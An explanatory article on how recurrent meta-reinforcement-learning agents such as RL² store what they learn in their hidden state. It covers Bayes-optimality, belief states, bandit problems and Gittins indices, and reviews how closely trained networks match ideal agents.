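# How recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agents represent what they have learned: Bayes-optimality, belief states and the prefrontal cortex

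## Agents that learn with their weights frozen

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an artificial agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In its best-known form, the agent is a recurrent neural network, which is a network with a memory. After training, the agent can improve at a new task from one attempt to the next even when all its connection weights are frozen. Neural networks normally learn by changing their weights. With the weights frozen, whatever the agent learns about the new task must be stored in its activity, the list of numbers that the network carries from each moment to the next. What those numbers represent is a question for both machine learning and neuroscience, since some researchers think the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way.

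### Reinforcement learning, bandits and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of interaction, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. When the policy is a neural network, the learning algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable.

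Training an agent by reinforcement learning takes a great deal of experience. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master a game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the gap largely to the program's lack of a good prior, which means it has to build from scratch the knowledge of the world that a person already has.

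The *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is about the simplest task in which an agent has something to find out. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed probability, unknown to the agent. Testing an uncertain arm uses up a pull, so the agent has to balance exploring against using the arm that looks best so far. *Regret* is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If one arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 40%, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.3 to the regret, whether or not that pull is rewarded.

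To play a bandit well an agent has to remember. An ordinary feedforward network computes its output from its present input alone and has no means of keeping a tally. A recurrent network also takes in its own earlier activity. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as two functions that share one set of weights, w:

yₜ = f_w(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

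sₜ = g_w(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y is the output (for an agent, the probabilities of its possible actions) and s is the *hidden state*, a vector of activity. The second line gives the network its memory. Once w is fixed, f and g stay the same, but the state changes with every input, and the output changes with it.

Plain recurrent networks are poor at retaining information for long. During training, an error signal has to travel back through time to the step at which the network should have stored the information, and it tends to shrink toward zero on the way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory* to solve this problem, and most of the agents in this literature use it. A memory cell in an LSTM feeds its value back to itself at full strength, so the value persists. Small trainable units called gates control when new information enters the cell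 and when its contents reach the rest of the network.

### The RL² recipe

Two groups arrived at the same design in 2016: Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. The name RL² comes from Duan's group, which treated learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm as itself a reinforcement-learning problem.

1. Draw a task at random from the *task distribution*, which fixes how likely each possible task is. Wang and colleagues began with two-armed bandits, choosing each arm's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1.
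2. Reset the hidden state, so that nothing carries over from the previous task.
3. Let the agent act. At every step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward which that action brought. It updates its hidden state and puts out probabilities for the next action. The first step has no last action or reward, so Duan and colleagues fill in placeholder values. A bandit offers nothing to observe, and Wang and colleagues supply the number of the current pull instead.
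4. Use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to change the weights in the direction of more reward over the whole encounter, then return to step 1 with a new task. Wang and colleagues did this for 20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each.
5. Freeze the weights and test the agent on newly drawn tasks. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new bandits. The hidden state still starts from its reset value, and still changes at every pull.

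The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return, averaged over the task distribution:

J(w) = E_task [ E_run [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ]

The formula has no term for exploration or for identifying the current task. The agent is never told which task it faces and gets no reward for guessing it. If it ends up exploring sensibly, that is because doing so brings more reward later in the same encounter, and the sum covers the whole encounter. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' bandits had eleven arms and lasted five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm had the lowest expected reward (0.55, against 1.4 for any of the others). The trained agent still pulled it first, then chose the 5-reward arm on every remaining pull.

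Reward drives the changes to the weights during training, and it is also an input to the network during both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues withheld this input and left the others unchanged, the agent performed at chance on every bandit task. This is expected, because neither arm is better than the other over the whole distribution of tasks, so a network that does not receive the results of its pulls has no basis for choosing between them.

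There are two kinds of learning, on two timescales. *Slow learning* changes the weights across thousands of tasks, while *fast learning* happens in the hidden state within one task, with the weights fixed. Duan and colleagues describe the fast algorithm as a computation whose state is stored in the network's activations, and the slow algorithm as the one that sets the weights. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls the slow algorithm the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. The two need not resemble each other. A slow algorithm that needs 20,000 bandits to train the weights can produce a network that adapts to a new bandit in a handful of pulls.

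Beck and colleagues acknowledge that this speed has drawbacks. Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the fast algorithm is fitted to the tasks it was trained on, so it may do badly on other kinds of task. Within the task distribution, meta-training in theory pushes the agent towards the *Bayes-optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected return for an agent that has not been told which task it is in.

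The original papers use the same words for different things. Wang and colleagues call one encounter with one task an episode, and a single pull a trial. Duan and colleagues call the whole encounter a trial, which may contain several episodes, with the hidden state preserved from one episode to the next. They needed the extra level for mazes, where their agent searched a small maze for a target and then started again in the same maze. Successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was making some use of what it had found. Occasionally, though, it lost track of where the target had been and went exploring again.

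### What came before

The idea of learning to learn is older than these networks. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after each block of choices. Wang and colleagues recount that well-practised monkeys guessed on their first choice with new objects and chose correctly from the second onward.

Cotter and Conwell had shown by 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn, because the signals circulating in its loops can take the place of weight changes. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, then found a practical way to train such networks. They gave a network sequences of examples, each generated by a different mathematical function, and trained it to predict the function's value at each new point, given the correct answer for the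 previous one. The network started afresh with each sequence. Of the architectures they compared, only the LSTM succeeded. After training, its error jumped whenever the function changed and then fell within a few examples. For a family of quadratic functions of two variables, about 35 examples were enough.

RL² keeps this design but replaces the correct answer with the last action and its reward. This makes the problem harder in one respect, because Hochreiter's network was given its examples, whereas a reinforcement learner sees only the results of the actions it tries and must learn to choose them well.

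Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat RL² as the first landmark in the development of memory-based meta-learning that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the memory as either the hidden state of a recurrent network or the context of a transformer, which is the past input available to it.

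### One bandit, two histories

A small example shows why the hidden state has to be where the fast learning happens. Take a network trained on Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits, freeze it, and suppose that it goes through two separate runs of five pulls. (The runs are invented, but either could occur, since the network draws its actions at random from the probabilities it puts out.)

| Pull | Run A | Run B |
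|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, no reward | left, no reward |
| 2 | left, reward | left, no reward |
| 3 | left, reward | right, reward |
| 4 | left, reward | right, reward |
| 5 | left, reward | left, reward |

On the sixth pull, the network has the same weights in both runs and receives the same input, which consists of the last action (left), its outcome (a reward) and the pull number (six). Yet the sensible choice differs. In run A the agent should go left, because the left arm has given a reward on all four tries and the right arm has failed on its only try. In run B it should go right, because the left arm has given a reward on one of three tries and the right arm on both of its tries. Starting from the uniform prior, the estimated reward probabilities in run B are 2/5 for left and 3/4 for right.

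A simple rule such as "repeat whatever was just rewarded" would choose left both times. If a network favours left in run A and right in run B, it must be using sₜ₋₁, the hidden state it brings to the sixth pull, because nothing else it can use differs between the runs. Resetting that state just before the pull would make the network give identical probabilities in both runs.

### Three grades of claim

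The example proves that the network has stored something about its past, but not what it has stored. The network could be keeping a list of everything that has happened. That would be wasteful for this bandit, because the network only needs to remember the number of successes and failures on each arm, as Mikulik and colleagues note. Five pulls of a two-armed bandit can produce 1,024 sequences of choices and outcomes, but only 56 different sets of counts. The counts determine the agent's ideal *belief state*, the probability it should assign to each possible version of the task given what it has seen. One might make three claims, each stronger than the last, about whether trained networks hold anything like this belief state.

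The most modest claim is that the agent behaves *as if* it held a belief. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes memory-based meta-learners this way, as acting as if they had a probabilistic model of what is coming. Researchers can test this claim without looking inside the network, by comparing the agent's choices and rewards with those of an ideal Bayesian player.

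A stronger claim is that the belief can be read from the agent's activity. To test this, researchers record the hidden state and try to recover from it what an ideal observer would believe at that moment. An early hint that this might work came from Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*. They trained a network on the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs and found that four of its memory cells encoded the current function in binary. A network trained on a family of functions with three adjustable parameters kept three continuous values instead.

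The boldest claim is that the agent *computes* by updating a belief, producing each new belief from only the previous one and the new observation. Mikulik and colleagues call this the structural claim, that trained agents perform Bayesian updates "under the hood". It has consequences that the other two claims lack. If the failed pull of the right arm came third in run A instead of first, the counts would be the same. An agent that works by updating a compact belief should then end up in the same state, or at least in one that leads to the same behaviour whatever happens next.

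An agent could pass the tests for the first two claims without ever updating a belief. Suppose it stores the full list of its pulls and works out the best action from that list each time. Its behaviour would be optimal, and anyone with access to the list could calculate the right belief from it.

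## Why training across tasks should produce a Bayes-optimal agent

Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent that fully optimises its training objective must behave like a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the task distribution, even though RL² training doesn't explicitly use beliefs or Bayes' rule. They first argue this for networks that only predict, then extend the argument to agents that act. The extension is mathematically valid, but it assumes that training finds the best policy, and training does this less reliably than it finds good predictions.

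### The argument for prediction

Suppose a network receives a sequence of observations and, before each one, outputs a probability for each possible value. Each sequence comes from a task θ, such as a coin with a particular bias, and training draws θ with probability P(θ). The history h is everything the network has observed so far in the sequence, and π(x | h) is the probability it gives to x coming next. If x does come next, the network's loss is the *log-loss*, −log π(x | h), which is zero if the network gave x probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

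Training can only measure the average loss over the sequences it happens to sample. With enough samples, that average comes close to the expected loss over all tasks, weighted by how often each task occurs:

L(π) = E_task [ E_run [ Σₜ −log π(xₜ | hₜ) ] ]

Statisticians call such an average a Monte Carlo estimate. The prior P(θ) enters only through the choice of training tasks and appears nowhere in the network or the loss function, so that choice matters a great deal. Ortega and colleagues point out that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5 but also with 29, since a fourth-degree polynomial runs through all five numbers. The better prediction depends on how often each kind of sequence turns up.

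The network never observes θ, so if a fair coin and a biased coin have both produced heads, tails, heads, it has to make the same prediction for both. The expected loss therefore splits into a separate problem for each history. In each problem, the network outputs one set of probabilities, and training scores them against everything that follows that history across all tasks.

The log-loss rewards honest frequencies. Suppose that heads follows a certain history two-thirds of the time. Predicting 2/3 gives an average loss of 0.637 (with natural logarithms), predicting 1/2 gives 0.693, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.838. In general, if the true probabilities are p and the network's are q, the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when q equals p. The best possible predictor is therefore

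π*(x | h) = P(x | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

This is the *posterior predictive distribution*. It averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the history. The weights P(θ | h) are the belief state, and each new observation changes them by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | h, x) ∝ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without being given Bayes' rule, because of how its training tasks are sampled. If half of 1,000 training coins are fair and half have heads on both sides, all 500 two-headed coins will start with two heads, as will about 125 of the fair ones. Two-headed coins make up 80% of the cases in which the network has just seen two heads, which is the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed. The next toss gives heads in 90% of those cases, and a network that matches this frequency makes the Bayesian prediction.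 Ortega and colleagues call the computation *amortised*, because training does it in advance and the finished network never has to work out a posterior explicitly.

The rest of the argument concerns memory, which for a recurrent network means the hidden state. If the network matches π* after every history, that state has to distinguish any two histories that call for different predictions, now or later. In other words, the state must be a *sufficient statistic*, a summary φ(h) that loses nothing relevant to the task:

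P(future | h) = P(future | φ(h))

The belief state is always a sufficient statistic. So is the complete list of observations.

### The coin lattice

Let the tasks be coins whose bias θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives a belief whose density is proportional to θ^heads × (1 − θ)^tails, and averaging θ over that belief gives

P(heads next) = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head (H), 1/2 again after HT, and 3/5 after HTH. Only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so HT and TH lead to the same belief, and a predictor can use a single state for both.

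Ortega and colleagues draw the resulting state machine as a lattice. Each node is a pair of counts (heads, tails) and has one outgoing arrow for each outcome of the next toss. From (0, 0), a head leads to (1, 0) and a tail to (0, 1). A tail from (1, 0) and a head from (0, 1) both lead to (1, 1). There are more than a million possible sequences of 20 tosses, but they end at only 21 nodes.

The state has to record both the current prediction and how much evidence is behind it. The right prediction is 1/2 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but after one more head it is 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second.

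To test whether a real network learns this structure, Ortega and colleagues trained one with 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. They then plotted its hidden states along the two directions in which those states varied most, and the plot closely resembled the lattice. They compared only one network, and only by eye, but later experiments measured the resemblance.

Other tasks require other statistics. Suppose the observations are measurements of an unknown mean, with normally distributed noise of known precision τ (one divided by the variance). For this task, the ideal predictor that Mikulik and colleagues use again keeps only two numbers, however long the sequence: an estimate m of the mean and the precision p of that estimate. After a measurement x, m becomes (pm + τx)/(p + τ) and p becomes p + τ.

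### Acting on a belief

Unlike a predictor's guesses about a coin, a bandit player's choices determine what it sees, so a good choice has to allow for what the player will learn from it. The standard approach is to make the belief part of the state of a new decision problem. The player does not know θ, but it can always calculate its belief about θ from its history. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes this new problem, known as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its states, called hyper-states, combine the visible situation with the current belief. The next observation and reward follow the probabilities that the belief implies, and the belief then changes by Bayes' rule.

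For a bandit whose arms pay 1 or 0 and have uniform priors, let α be one plus the number of successes on an arm, and β one plus the number of failures. In *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a pull moves the arm from (α, β) to (α + 1, β) with probability α/(α + β), and otherwise to (α, β + 1).

The best policy then follows from the *Bellman recursion*, which works backward from the end of the game. Let c stand for the counts on all the arms, and let Vₙ(c) be the highest expected return with n pulls left, so that V₀ = 0. Writing p for the current success probability α/(α + β) of arm a,

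Qₙ(a, c) = p [1 + γ Vₙ₋₁(c after a success on a)] + (1 − p) γ Vₙ₋₁(c after a failure on a)

Vₙ(c) = the largest Qₙ(a, c) over all arms a

Information has value in the recursion, even without a bonus for exploring, because a success and a failure lead to different counts, and the player may choose differently depending on the counts.

This recursion maximises the same expected return, J(w), that RL² training estimates from sampled tasks. An RL² network is not given θ either, so the best policy it could learn is the Bayes-optimal one.

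### Two pulls and one unknown arm

Suppose a player has two pulls and no discounting. One arm is known to pay 1 with probability 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability that has a uniform prior, so its expected reward is 0.50.

Pulling the known arm twice is worth 1.10. If the player tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.50 from that pull. Half the time the pull succeeds, which raises the arm's expected reward to 2/3, and the player stays with it. The other half of the time the expected reward drops to 1/3, and the player switches to the known arm. The total is

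0.50 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

So the unknown arm is the slightly better first choice, because choosing it lowers the expected reward by 0.05 on the first pull but raises it by 0.058 on the second.

A *greedy* player, who always takes the arm with the higher expected reward, never tries the unknown arm. *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis from the belief and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Here it draws a value of θ between 0 and 1 and pulls the unknown arm if the value exceeds 0.55, which happens 45% of the time.

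| Player | Tries the unknown arm first | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never | 1.100 |
| Thompson sampling | 45% of the time | 1.074 |
| Bayes-optimal | always | 1.108 |
| Told θ in advance | 45% of the time | 1.303 |

Thompson sampling does worst because it ignores how many pulls are left, so it keeps experimenting even on the last one, when no later pull can benefit. Over a long game it would overtake the greedy player, who never pulls the unknown arm and so never finds out whether it is better. The last row shows how much reward is lost by not knowing the task in advance. As Hoppmann and Scholz note, even a Bayes-optimal agent typically earns less early on than an agent that already knows the task.

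The training signal determines which of these players a network becomes. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a Thompson sampler. An expert who knows θ supplies the correct action at each step, and the network learns to predict that action under the log-loss. In the two-pull game, the expert would choose the unknown arm in 45% of tasks, so the best prediction before any evidence is a 45% chance of that arm. A network that samples its actions from its predictions is then Thompson sampling. The history it sees during training must contain its own actions, because the expert's actions would reveal something about θ. A network that learns from reward instead of from an expert does best by trying the unknown arm in every task.

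The gap between the two strategies can be wide in larger problems. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues consider a small grid in which an agent must find a goal hidden in one of several cells. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order. A Thompson-sampling agent picks one possible cell, walks straight to it, then picks another, so it often revisits cells. Each agent had six attempts of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that already knew where the goal was from its second attempt onward, while the Thompson-sampling agent took until its sixth.

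### Gittins indices

With 20 pulls, the recursion has to cover 10,626 sets of counts for two arms, which is easy for a computer, and about 138 billion for ten. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Richard Bellman with the exact solution in 1956 and John Gittins with the first practical one, for a particular kind of bandit, in 1979. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which a well-known researcher said the bandit problem was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

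Gittins' method gives each arm a score that depends on that arm alone. This score, the *Gittins index*, is the sure payment per pull that would leave the player indifferent between trying the arm and taking the payment from now on. For the unknown arm above, the index is 0.5 with one pull left, 5/9 (about 0.556) with two, and 13/22 (about 0.591) with three. The known arm's 0.55 falls between the first two values, so the unknown arm is worth trying with two pulls left but not with one.

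Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits Bradt and colleagues (1956) with showing that such an index gives the optimal choice when the other arm's expected reward is known. Gittins proved more generally that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal for any number of independent arms when the game goes on forever and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ.

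The theorem does not hold for games of fixed length. An arm that nobody pulls keeps its index in an endless discounted game, but in a game with a fixed end, every uncertain arm's index falls as the pulls run out. Lattimore gives a counterexample with two pulls and normally distributed rewards, in which the second arm is less uncertain than the first. The index rule chooses the second arm if its prior mean is more than about 0.082 above the first arm's, but the optimal player chooses it only if the lead is more than about 0.116. Such errors seem to reduce the total reward only slightly. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, compared the finite-game index with the exact solution on two-armed bandits of up to 70 pulls, and recommends the index as the more practical algorithm. Lattimore found the two almost indistinguishable in short games with two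 arms. Mikulik and colleagues use Gittins indices as the Bayes-optimal benchmark for bandits of 20 pulls, so strictly they compare their networks with an approximation to the optimum.

### Where the premises can fail

Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the trained agent will be Bayes-optimal if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

The first condition is that the network has enough capacity, meaning enough distinguishable states to hold a sufficient statistic. How many states it needs depends on the tasks. Coin flips require relatively few because many sequences share a node. Ortega and colleagues note that in the worst case no two histories are interchangeable, and the number of cases the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Even a network with enough capacity may not learn the solution. Mikulik and colleagues report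 that layers only three units wide would in principle be enough for their prediction tasks, but the smallest networks trained slowly and erratically, so the researchers chose a width of 32.

Ortega and colleagues also require that the hidden state start from the same value for every task, which RL² ensures by resetting it. If the starting value depended on θ, the network could learn to use that value as a label for the task, and its predictions would no longer average over the whole prior.

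A common starting point can also arise by accident. An agent with finitely many states that trains on one endless stream of data must keep returning to at least one of them. Each stretch between visits then works like a new task that starts from that state, so the agent may meta-learn without anyone intending it. Ortega and colleagues regard this as a safety concern because designers cannot easily control what the agent learns this way.

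The guarantee covers only new tasks from the training distribution. For prediction, a mismatch often adds little loss. The Bayesian predictor gives any sequence at least P(θ) times its probability under task θ, so its total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true θ by at most log(1/P(θ)). For a task that makes up one in a thousand training draws, the excess is at most 6.9 nats, however long the sequence, but there is no such limit for a task that never appears in training.

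A wrong prior can do much more damage in a bandit. If the known arm gives a reward of 0.60 instead of 0.55, its reward is above the unknown arm's index of 5/9, so the Bayes-optimal player pulls the known arm twice. If this player is tested on tasks where the unknown arm always has a success probability of 0.9, it gets 1.2 in total, whereas pulling the unknown arm twice would give 1.8 on average. Because it never pulls the unknown arm, it never sees evidence that its prior is wrong. Lattimore shows that, with normally distributed rewards and priors, an index player recovers from a bad prior if the game is long enough. He also warns that the loss of reward before then can be large, whereas in prediction the data soon correct a poor prior.

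An ideal Bayesian with the wrong prior would also make these mistakes, but a network may make others. For example, if a sequence is much longer than any in training, the network may reach states it has never been in, and the argument does not determine how it will update them.

### Why a policy is harder to train than a predictor

An agent is harder to train than a predictor because it sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor gets the correct answer at every step, whatever it guessed. Ortega and colleagues say the network has to learn the consequences of its policy, using data from that policy, while the policy is still changing. They propose starting with random actions and reducing the randomness slowly, so that the network can estimate the value of choices that look poor before it abandons them.

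The two-pull game shows how this can go wrong. Trying the unknown arm pays off only if the player responds correctly to the result, which the network does not yet do early in training. If its second pull is random, starting with the unknown arm earns an average reward of 1.025 and starting with the known arm earns 1.075, so training discourages exploring. Exploring becomes the better choice only when the network picks the right second pull more than 13 times out of 14. By then it may rarely try the unknown arm, which leaves it little chance to learn how to respond to the result.

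*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies this as a general failure of training on total reward. It occurs when exploring lowers immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent then exploits reliably. In such tasks, leading methods earned little no matter how long they trained. To address this, the paper trains two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that recurrent agents can in principle encode the belief in their hidden state and act optimally on it, but in practice may struggle when good exploration takes many steps and is very different from exploitation.

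*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that the difficulty lies in finding the policy rather than in forming the belief. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to find out whether the current task rewarded going forward or backward. It received no reward until it was more than 5 units from its starting point, so the best plan was to go far enough in one direction to find out, and turn around if that direction was wrong. RL² failed completely, with an average return of −0.7. An agent that was given the exact belief at every step also failed, with −3.0. The same agent scored 824 when training included a bonus for reaching unfamiliar combinations of position and belief.

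Reward-trained agents do sometimes learn to give up immediate reward for information. They did so in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, but there the information was worth far more than the reward they gave up. Even bandits without this obstacle take more training than prediction tasks. Mikulik and colleagues used layers of 32 units and 10 million training steps for their prediction tasks, and 256 units and 100 million steps for their bandits.

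### Sufficient but not minimal

If all the premises hold, a predictor's hidden state is a sufficient statistic, but it need not be minimal, meaning that it may keep more information than the task requires. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a network that uses different states for HT and TH but makes the same later predictions from both has the same loss as one that merges them. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that training runs with different random starting weights can produce different state machines. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their own trained networks kept such surplus distinctions. Restricting a network's capacity might remove some of them, but they caution that too strong a restriction leaves too few states for optimal behaviour.

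An agent that learns from reward may also keep less than the full belief in its hidden state, because optimal play doesn't always require all of it. On the last pull of a bandit, the hidden state only needs to indicate which arm has the higher expected reward. In the two-pull game with a known arm worth 0.60, the best policy is to pull that arm twice, which requires no memory of the outcomes.

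## How closely trained agents match the optimum

In theory, a fully trained agent earns as much reward as the Bayes-optimal player. Researchers can check this on simple tasks, where they can calculate what the Bayes-optimal player would do. Trained agents come very close to optimal on most of these tasks, but the bandit results are harder to interpret than the prediction results.

### Regret on two-armed bandits

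Wang and colleagues compared their agent, a network of 48 LSTM units, with three standard algorithms on two-armed bandits of 100 pulls: Gittins indices, Thompson sampling and UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version Lattimore describes, the bonus is √(α log t / n), where t is the number of the current pull, n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and α is a constant, so arms pulled less often get a larger bonus. The trained agent had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but higher regret than Gittins indices.

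This result reflects good training runs rather than typical ones. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor, picked the five agents that did best on 150 test bandits, and reported their regret on another 150.

They also trained agents on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so that each arm's results also gave information about the other. If the prior is uniform and the left arm gives a reward on the first pull, the player should expect a reward from the left arm with probability 2/3 in either kind of bandit. For the right arm, the probability is 1/3 if the arms are correlated and 1/2 if they are independent. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues plotted the regret of agents trained on correlated and on independent arms, using a bandit with probabilities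 of 0.25 and 0.75. The agent trained on correlated arms found the better arm sooner. This benefit depends on the arms being correlated. In the 2016 experiments, agents trained on correlated arms did worse than the others when the arms were independent.

The 2016 experiments used four sets of correlated bandits. In one, the left arm's reward probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The others had fixed pairs of probabilities, which were 0.1 and 0.9 (easy), 0.25 and 0.75 (medium), or 0.4 and 0.6 (hard). The ideal policy is the same for all four. Both arms give the same information, so an agent never needs to explore. It can count each success on the left and each failure on the right as a vote for the left arm, count everything else as a vote for the right, and choose the arm with more votes.

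An agent that had learned this rule would do equally well whichever set it had trained on. Agents trained on the easy and medium bandits transferred well, and on the hard bandits they matched or slightly beat agents trained on them. Agents trained on the hard bandits transferred relatively poorly. They probably had not fully learned the rule, at least for long winning streaks, which were rare in their training. A wrong prior can't explain the poor transfer, because the ideal rule is the same for every set.

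Wang and colleagues report that agents trained on correlated arms performed about as well as Gittins indices on correlated bandits. But Gittins indices are computed as if the arms were independent, and the majority rule would outperform them here, so matching them doesn't show that the agents were optimal.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues made a broader comparison, with ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each task.

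| | Prediction | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 with coins, 3 with three-sided dice, 2 with exponentially distributed values, 2 with normally distributed values | 2 with rewards of 0 or 1, 2 with normally distributed rewards |
| Units per layer | 32 | 256 |
| Numbers in the LSTM's state | 64 | 512 |
| Training steps | 10 million | 100 million |
| Training objective | low log-loss | high discounted reward (γ = 0.95) |
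| Measure of mismatch | KL divergence | difference in reward |

For predictions, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is the extra log-loss from predicting q instead of the ideal p. They summed it over the 20 steps and averaged the total over 500 sequences. Only one prediction is ideal after each history, so any departure from it increases the divergence.

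A bandit task can have several optimal policies. When both arms have the same prior, for example, a player can try either one first. If one optimal player always starts on the left and another always starts on the right, the KL divergence between their first choices is infinite, even though they expect the same reward. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared total rewards, averaged over 500 episodes. To reduce noise, they counted the true expected reward of each chosen arm instead of the sampled reward.

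This measure is less strict because it doesn't detect differences in behaviour that leave reward unchanged, and because episodes in which the network does better than the ideal player can cancel out episodes in which it does worse.

By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal agents. Wang and colleagues' agents had performed worse than the Gittins player, but they had fewer units, trained on only two million pulls in total, and played games five times as long.

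The networks also still matched the ideal agents when episodes ran for 30 steps, ten more than in training. This is a fairly mild test of generalisation, because each new observation changes the ideal prediction less as evidence builds up. If a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform distribution, the first toss moves the ideal prediction by 1/6, but the twenty-first by at most 0.04.

### The wrong yardstick for a short game

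The bandit results depend on how close to optimal the Gittins player is. Gittins indices are optimal for endless discounted play, but both groups used games of fixed length.

Wang and colleagues describe Gittins indices as Bayes-optimal for fixed-length games. They used software from a group that had argued something similar. *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms*, by Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, applies Gittins' argument to such games. Lattimore points out that a 2012 paper by the same three researchers claimed optimality without proof, and that counterexamples already existed. The mistake has little effect on Wang and colleagues' conclusion, because their agent did worse than the Gittins player, and an optimal player would do at least as well as the Gittins player.

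The choice of index matters more for Mikulik and colleagues. Their appendix gives the exact recursion for a 20-pull game, then replaces its values with Gittins indices. It cites a paper by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey on an unrelated subject for the method of calculation. They probably meant to cite a different Edwards, whose *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) covers the same two kinds of reward, but for games that never end and in which future rewards are discounted.

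Edwards' method compares an uncertain arm with a safe payment λ per pull. It calculates how much the player gains by having the uncertain arm available:

V = max( mean − λ + γ × expected V after one more pull, 0 )

The index is the lowest λ for which V is zero, and the method finds it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

With γ = 0.95, the pulls after the twentieth carry about 36% of the total weight in an endless game (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A player using these indices therefore explores partly to improve choices on pulls that will never happen. For example, an untried arm with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.76, no matter how few pulls are left. On the last pull, the player would choose this arm over one with a known expected reward of 0.70, although the untried arm's expected reward is only 0.50.

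If Mikulik and colleagues used these indices, their benchmark was somewhat below the true optimum, and a network that had learned to stop exploring near the end could have beaten it. Their measure would not show this, because it is the absolute difference in reward, which is the same for a surplus as for a shortfall. A smaller mismatch is that they trained the networks on discounted reward but compared undiscounted totals.

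The bandit results therefore show that the networks earned about as much reward as a strong strategy, but not how close they came to the best possible one. Scully and Terenin note that Gittins indices often work well outside the setting in which they are optimal, so the networks may still be close to optimal. The prediction results are more certain because the ideal predictors are exact.

### Uneven progress during training

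Mikulik and colleagues also tracked the ten networks for each task during training. At regular intervals, they measured how much each network's behaviour differed from the other networks' and the ideal agent's, and plotted these distances on a two-dimensional map. The networks took different paths at first but ended up close to the ideal agent. This supports Ortega and colleagues' prediction that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of training, meaning that further training doesn't move the agent away from it.

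Training is less reliable on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues built a visual version of Harlow's experiment, in which the agent had to learn which of two pictures brought a reward. Even with the best training settings, only 26% of runs reached top performance with a single LSTM, and 43% with two stacked LSTMs.

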